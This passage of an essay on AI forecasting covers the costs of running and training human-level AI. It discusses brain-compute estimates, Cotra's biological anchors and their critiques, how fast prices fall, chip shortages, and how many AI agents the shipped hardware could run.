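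The energy gap between an H100 and a brain has little effect on the price. Electricity for one H100 and its overhead costs about 13 cents an hour, roughly a thousandth of the engineer's wage. The gap matters more for the number of AI workers, because a gigawatt powers about 570,000 H100s but could power 50 million brains.

Memory looks like a bigger problem. Moravec estimated that the brain's 100 trillion synapses store about a byte each, or 100 terabytes in all. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding that much would take 1,250 of them, at about $3,400 an hour, which is far too expensive for a single artificial worker. But copies of the same AI can share one set of parameters, as a chatbot's users do, and 1,250 H100s also do enough arithmetic for about 1,250 copies. Running them all together could therefore bring the cost of human-level AI back down to about $2.74 an hour per copy,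 plus the cost of whatever memory each copy needs for its own work.

### Cotra's biological anchors

The price of running a brain-sized AI doesn't include the cost of training it. Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, tried to account for training in a 2020 report that used Carlsmith's estimate. She forecast when "transformative" AI might arrive, assuming it would require a model that could do almost everything remote workers do. For each future year, she compared the compute needed to train such a model with the amount a developer could afford. The affordable amount depends on hardware prices and how much developers will spend, while better algorithms reduce the amount needed.

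Cotra estimated the compute needed from several biological reference points, the "anchors" of the title. For the main ones, she assumed a model that does about as much computation per second as the brain, then used scaling laws to estimate how much training it would need. The estimate depends heavily on how long the model must act before it gets feedback. If that takes a year instead of a second, each training example needs about 30 million times as much computation. The largest anchor was all the computation done by animals' nervous systems over the course of evolution.

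Cotra's weighted average of the anchors gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to *Biological Anchors*, an essay on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten. In 2022 she moved her median to about 2040. She had come to think that automating AI research would be enough to transform the world, and that a model could learn to do this research from tasks with fairly quick feedback.

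Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, from February 2026, looks at why even the revised date had begun to seem late. It draws on a review by John Crox, who compared Cotra's inputs, and those of Davidson's later model, with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025:

| Yearly growth | Forecast | Epoch AI's data |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute in the largest runs | 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
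| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

Cotra's forecasts of spending and hardware prices were close. About three-quarters of the error, measured in doublings, came from her forecast of algorithmic progress, the input she had said she spent the least time on. She based that rate mainly on Hernandez and Brown's study of image classifiers, then lowered it because she expected slower progress on broader tasks.

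Faster growth in effective compute brings the date much closer. Suppose human-level AI needs 10^12 times as much effective compute as the largest run of 2020. Developers would reach that amount in 22 years if effective compute grew 3.6-fold a year, and in 12 years if it grew 10.7-fold. Cotra's median was later than the 22-year figure implies, partly because she expected growth in spending to slow. When Crox put the new growth rates into Davidson's model, its estimate for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030. The 2030 estimate assumes the recent pace continues, but algorithmic progress may slow when growth in compute does.

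### "The trick that never works"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had rejected the whole approach in 2021. His essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* begins with an imaginary conversation about Moravec's 1988 forecast of strong AI by about 2010. Yudkowsky argued that machines will not use computation the way brains do, so the brain's computation is a poor guide to how much a machine needs. That amount depends on which algorithms people know, and a new kind of algorithm could change it enormously. At Cotra's growth rates, a discovery that cut the requirement a millionfold would bring the date forward by 11 years, and nobody could predict that discovery from trends in hardware prices.

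Defenders of the report replied that it was meant more to set an upper bound on the date than to pinpoint it. If known methods would work with enough compute, human-level AI should arrive by the time someone can afford that compute, and a discovery can only bring the date forward. This is a fair defence of the calculation, but it is also a reason not to use the result as a best guess, because a forecast centred on an upper bound will tend to be too late, as Yudkowsky said this one was.

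Alexander replied in 2026 that the new kind of algorithm had not been needed. He argued that progress since 2020 had come mostly from more compute and steady improvements in method, as Cotra had assumed, and that correcting her inputs gives a plausible date. He also credited Yudkowsky with a good argument for earlier dates, since either current methods would succeed quickly or researchers would find better ones before the 2050s.

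A comment by David Schneider-Joseph in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* supports Yudkowsky on a more specific point. Cotra estimated that the algorithms of 2020 were about 300 times less efficient than the brain, give or take a factor of ten. Schneider-Joseph noted that she based this mostly on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. These would have given nearly the same answer 20 years earlier or later. But even at Cotra's slow rate of 1.3-fold a year, algorithms improve about 190-fold in 20 years, so the same answer can't be right at both dates.

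The model's flexibility is another weakness. One forecaster recalled changing the inputs in Cotra's spreadsheet to more realistic values at the time and getting a median of about 2030. This shows that the structure could produce a good forecast, but also that the result depended mostly on the choice of inputs. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety group Apollo Research, criticised the model for treating rates such as algorithmic progress as single numbers. Using ranges would have made early dates look more likely.

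Some newer forecasts don't use the brain as a reference point. The AI Futures Project estimates the compute needed for an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It bases the estimate on METR's time horizons, which measure what AI can already do. Yudkowsky's main objection has less force against this approach, but the approach still depends on a trend continuing.

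### The method's record

In 2015, 10^15 FLOP/s cost about $100 an hour, according to Grace. Carlsmith's central estimate is that this is enough computing power to run a human-level AI. If so, the hardware already cost about as much as a well-paid worker then. Cheap hardware was clearly not enough to make human-level AI practical. In late 2026, the best agents can do many software tasks and about 40% of a set of freelance projects, but none has met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

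Training explains part of the delay. A brain that does 10^15 FLOP/s does about 10^24 FLOP in 30 years. Training GPT-3 took about a third of that in 2020, while Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, the largest known run, took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 500 times the brain's 30-year total. Developers have therefore passed that total without producing an AI that can replace a typical employee. Either today's methods learn much less efficiently than people do, or the brain does more than 10^15 FLOP/s. If it does 10^17 FLOP/s, Grok 4's training equals about five times the brain's 30-year total.

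The record is better over longer periods. Someone who followed Moravec in 1998 would have expected human-level machines around 2030, which is still quite possible. They would have correctly expected AI to become far more capable as computing got cheaper. However, estimates of the brain's computing power vary too widely to show whether a date like 2015 is more likely than one like 2035. In the 2020s, benchmarks and tests of real work give better evidence about the next few years than any comparison with the brain.

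### How long from the first to an affordable one?

Suppose a developer builds a human-level AI that costs more to run than the people it could replace. Hardware prices can help to estimate how long it will stay uncompetitive. Let r be the cost ratio at the start and g the factor by which the price falls each year. After t years the ratio is r ÷ g^t, and setting this equal to one gives:

years to wait = ln(r) ÷ ln(g)

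| Yearly price fall | What it assumes | r = 10 | r = 100 | r = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13-fold | Prices fall as fast as on benchmarks since 2023 | 0.9 years | 1.8 years | 2.7 years |
| 5-fold | Real work gets cheaper more slowly than test scores | 1.4 years | 2.9 years | 4.3 years |
| 2.1-fold | Chips improve 1.49-fold and methods only 1.4-fold | 3.1 years | 6.2 years | 9.3 years |
| 1.49-fold | Only chips improve | 5.8 years | 11.5 years | 17.3 years |

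The fastest rate suits an AI that developers can easily imitate with smaller models, as they have done for most new abilities so far. Even that rate may be too slow at first, since prices fall fastest just after a model reaches a new score. If the rate slows steadily over two years from 75-fold to 4.7-fold a year, in line with Roodman's price data, a ratio of 100 falls to 1 in about 1.4 years.

Fivefold a year is a more cautious choice, because benchmarks probably overstate how fast real work gets cheaper. The 2.1-fold rate would apply if small models can't do general work, so developers have to keep running very large ones and can save money only through better chips and modest improvements in method. Costs would fall at the rate of hardware alone only if every other saving stopped, which has not happened in the recent data. But a human-level AI could itself look for ways to cut its costs,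 and none of the four rates includes that.

Human-level AI may be practical as soon as it exists. On METR's software tasks, successful agents already cost about 3% as much as people. If human-level AI is an ordinary successor to these agents, it could cost less than people from the first day. A long wait is more likely if the first system gets its ability from an enormous amount of inference, such as thousands of attempts at each task. OpenAI's o3 did something like this on ARC-AGI.

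### How a shortage could lengthen the wait

The formula assumes that buyers can get as many chips as they want at a price that keeps falling. If a shortage doubles the price of computing, it adds ln(2) ÷ ln(g) years to the wait, which is about three months if g is 13 and 21 months if g is 1.49.

Human-level AI could cause a much larger shortage. If one H100 could do the work of a $100-an-hour employee, companies would be willing to pay nearly $100 an hour to rent it, 36 times the October 2026 rent. They would bid up the price until manufacturers made more chips, wages fell or companies ran out of work worth doing. The AI would cost nearly as much as a person for anyone who had to rent chips, and chip owners would collect most of the savings. A 36-fold rise in rent would add 1.4 years to the wait if efficiency were improving 13-fold a year, and nine years if only chips were improving.

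Each AI agent needs a lot of memory for its key-value cache, and agents were already straining the supply of memory in 2026. According to *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* (Downing, 2026), agents used 7.3 trillion tokens on the marketplace OpenRouter, while people used 1.4 trillion.

### How many agents could the chips run?

Epoch AI estimates that the chips shipped from 2025 through 2027 could run about 30 to 170 million agents at once on leading models. Li and Bye (2026) count one agent as a single session running nonstop on the kind of model that powers Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. High-bandwidth memory limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make, so their paper, *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, starts from projected shipments of this memory, converts them into a number of GB300s, and multiplies by the number of agents each GB300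 can run.

An agent that runs all 168 hours of the week works as many hours as 4.2 full-time employees working about 40 hours each. In total, the agents would work as many hours as about 140 to 720 million full-time employees, compared with about 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. On DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, the same chips could run 1.9 billion agents, which would work as many hours as 8 billion full-time employees.

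Comparing hardware with the human brain instead gives a much less certain answer. Epoch AI estimated that about 48,000 racks of GB200s and GB300s had been sold by May 2026. At full speed in 4-bit arithmetic, they could do 4.2 × 10^22 operations a second, enough for 42 million brains at 10^15 FLOP/s each. But across Carlsmith's range of estimates for the brain, the number of brains varies from 420,000 to 4.2 billion. Li and Bye's estimate is more useful because it starts from existing models, although those models are not yet human-level.

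If human-level AI needs a huge training run, its developer will have enough chips to run many copies as soon as training ends. A comment on *Counting AGIs* cites Holden Karnofsky's 2022 claim that the computing power used to create the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. At 10^15 FLOP/s per copy, that implies a training run of about 10^31 FLOP. At the same speed, the compute that trained Grok 4 would run only about 16,000 copies for a year. The first human-level AI could therefore be scarce if training it takes little compute.

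These figures count working hours and don't show how many jobs agents could do. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025) estimated that OpenAI alone had enough inference compute for tens of millions of digital workers, but only on a narrow set of tasks. Companies also use much of their compute for research and training. If only a fifth of the chips in Li and Bye's estimate served paying customers, that fifth would supply as many hours as roughly 28 to 144 million full-time workers.

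Even that may be more than customers want to buy at 2026 prices. Li and Bye calculate that a fifth of the compute would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year at those prices. Leading developers' revenue is on course for about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. To sell all of that capacity for $1 trillion, developers would have to cut prices by a factor of 2.6 to 5.3. If prices fall 13-fold a year, that would take about four to eight months. Developers would still need customers with enough work that agents can do.
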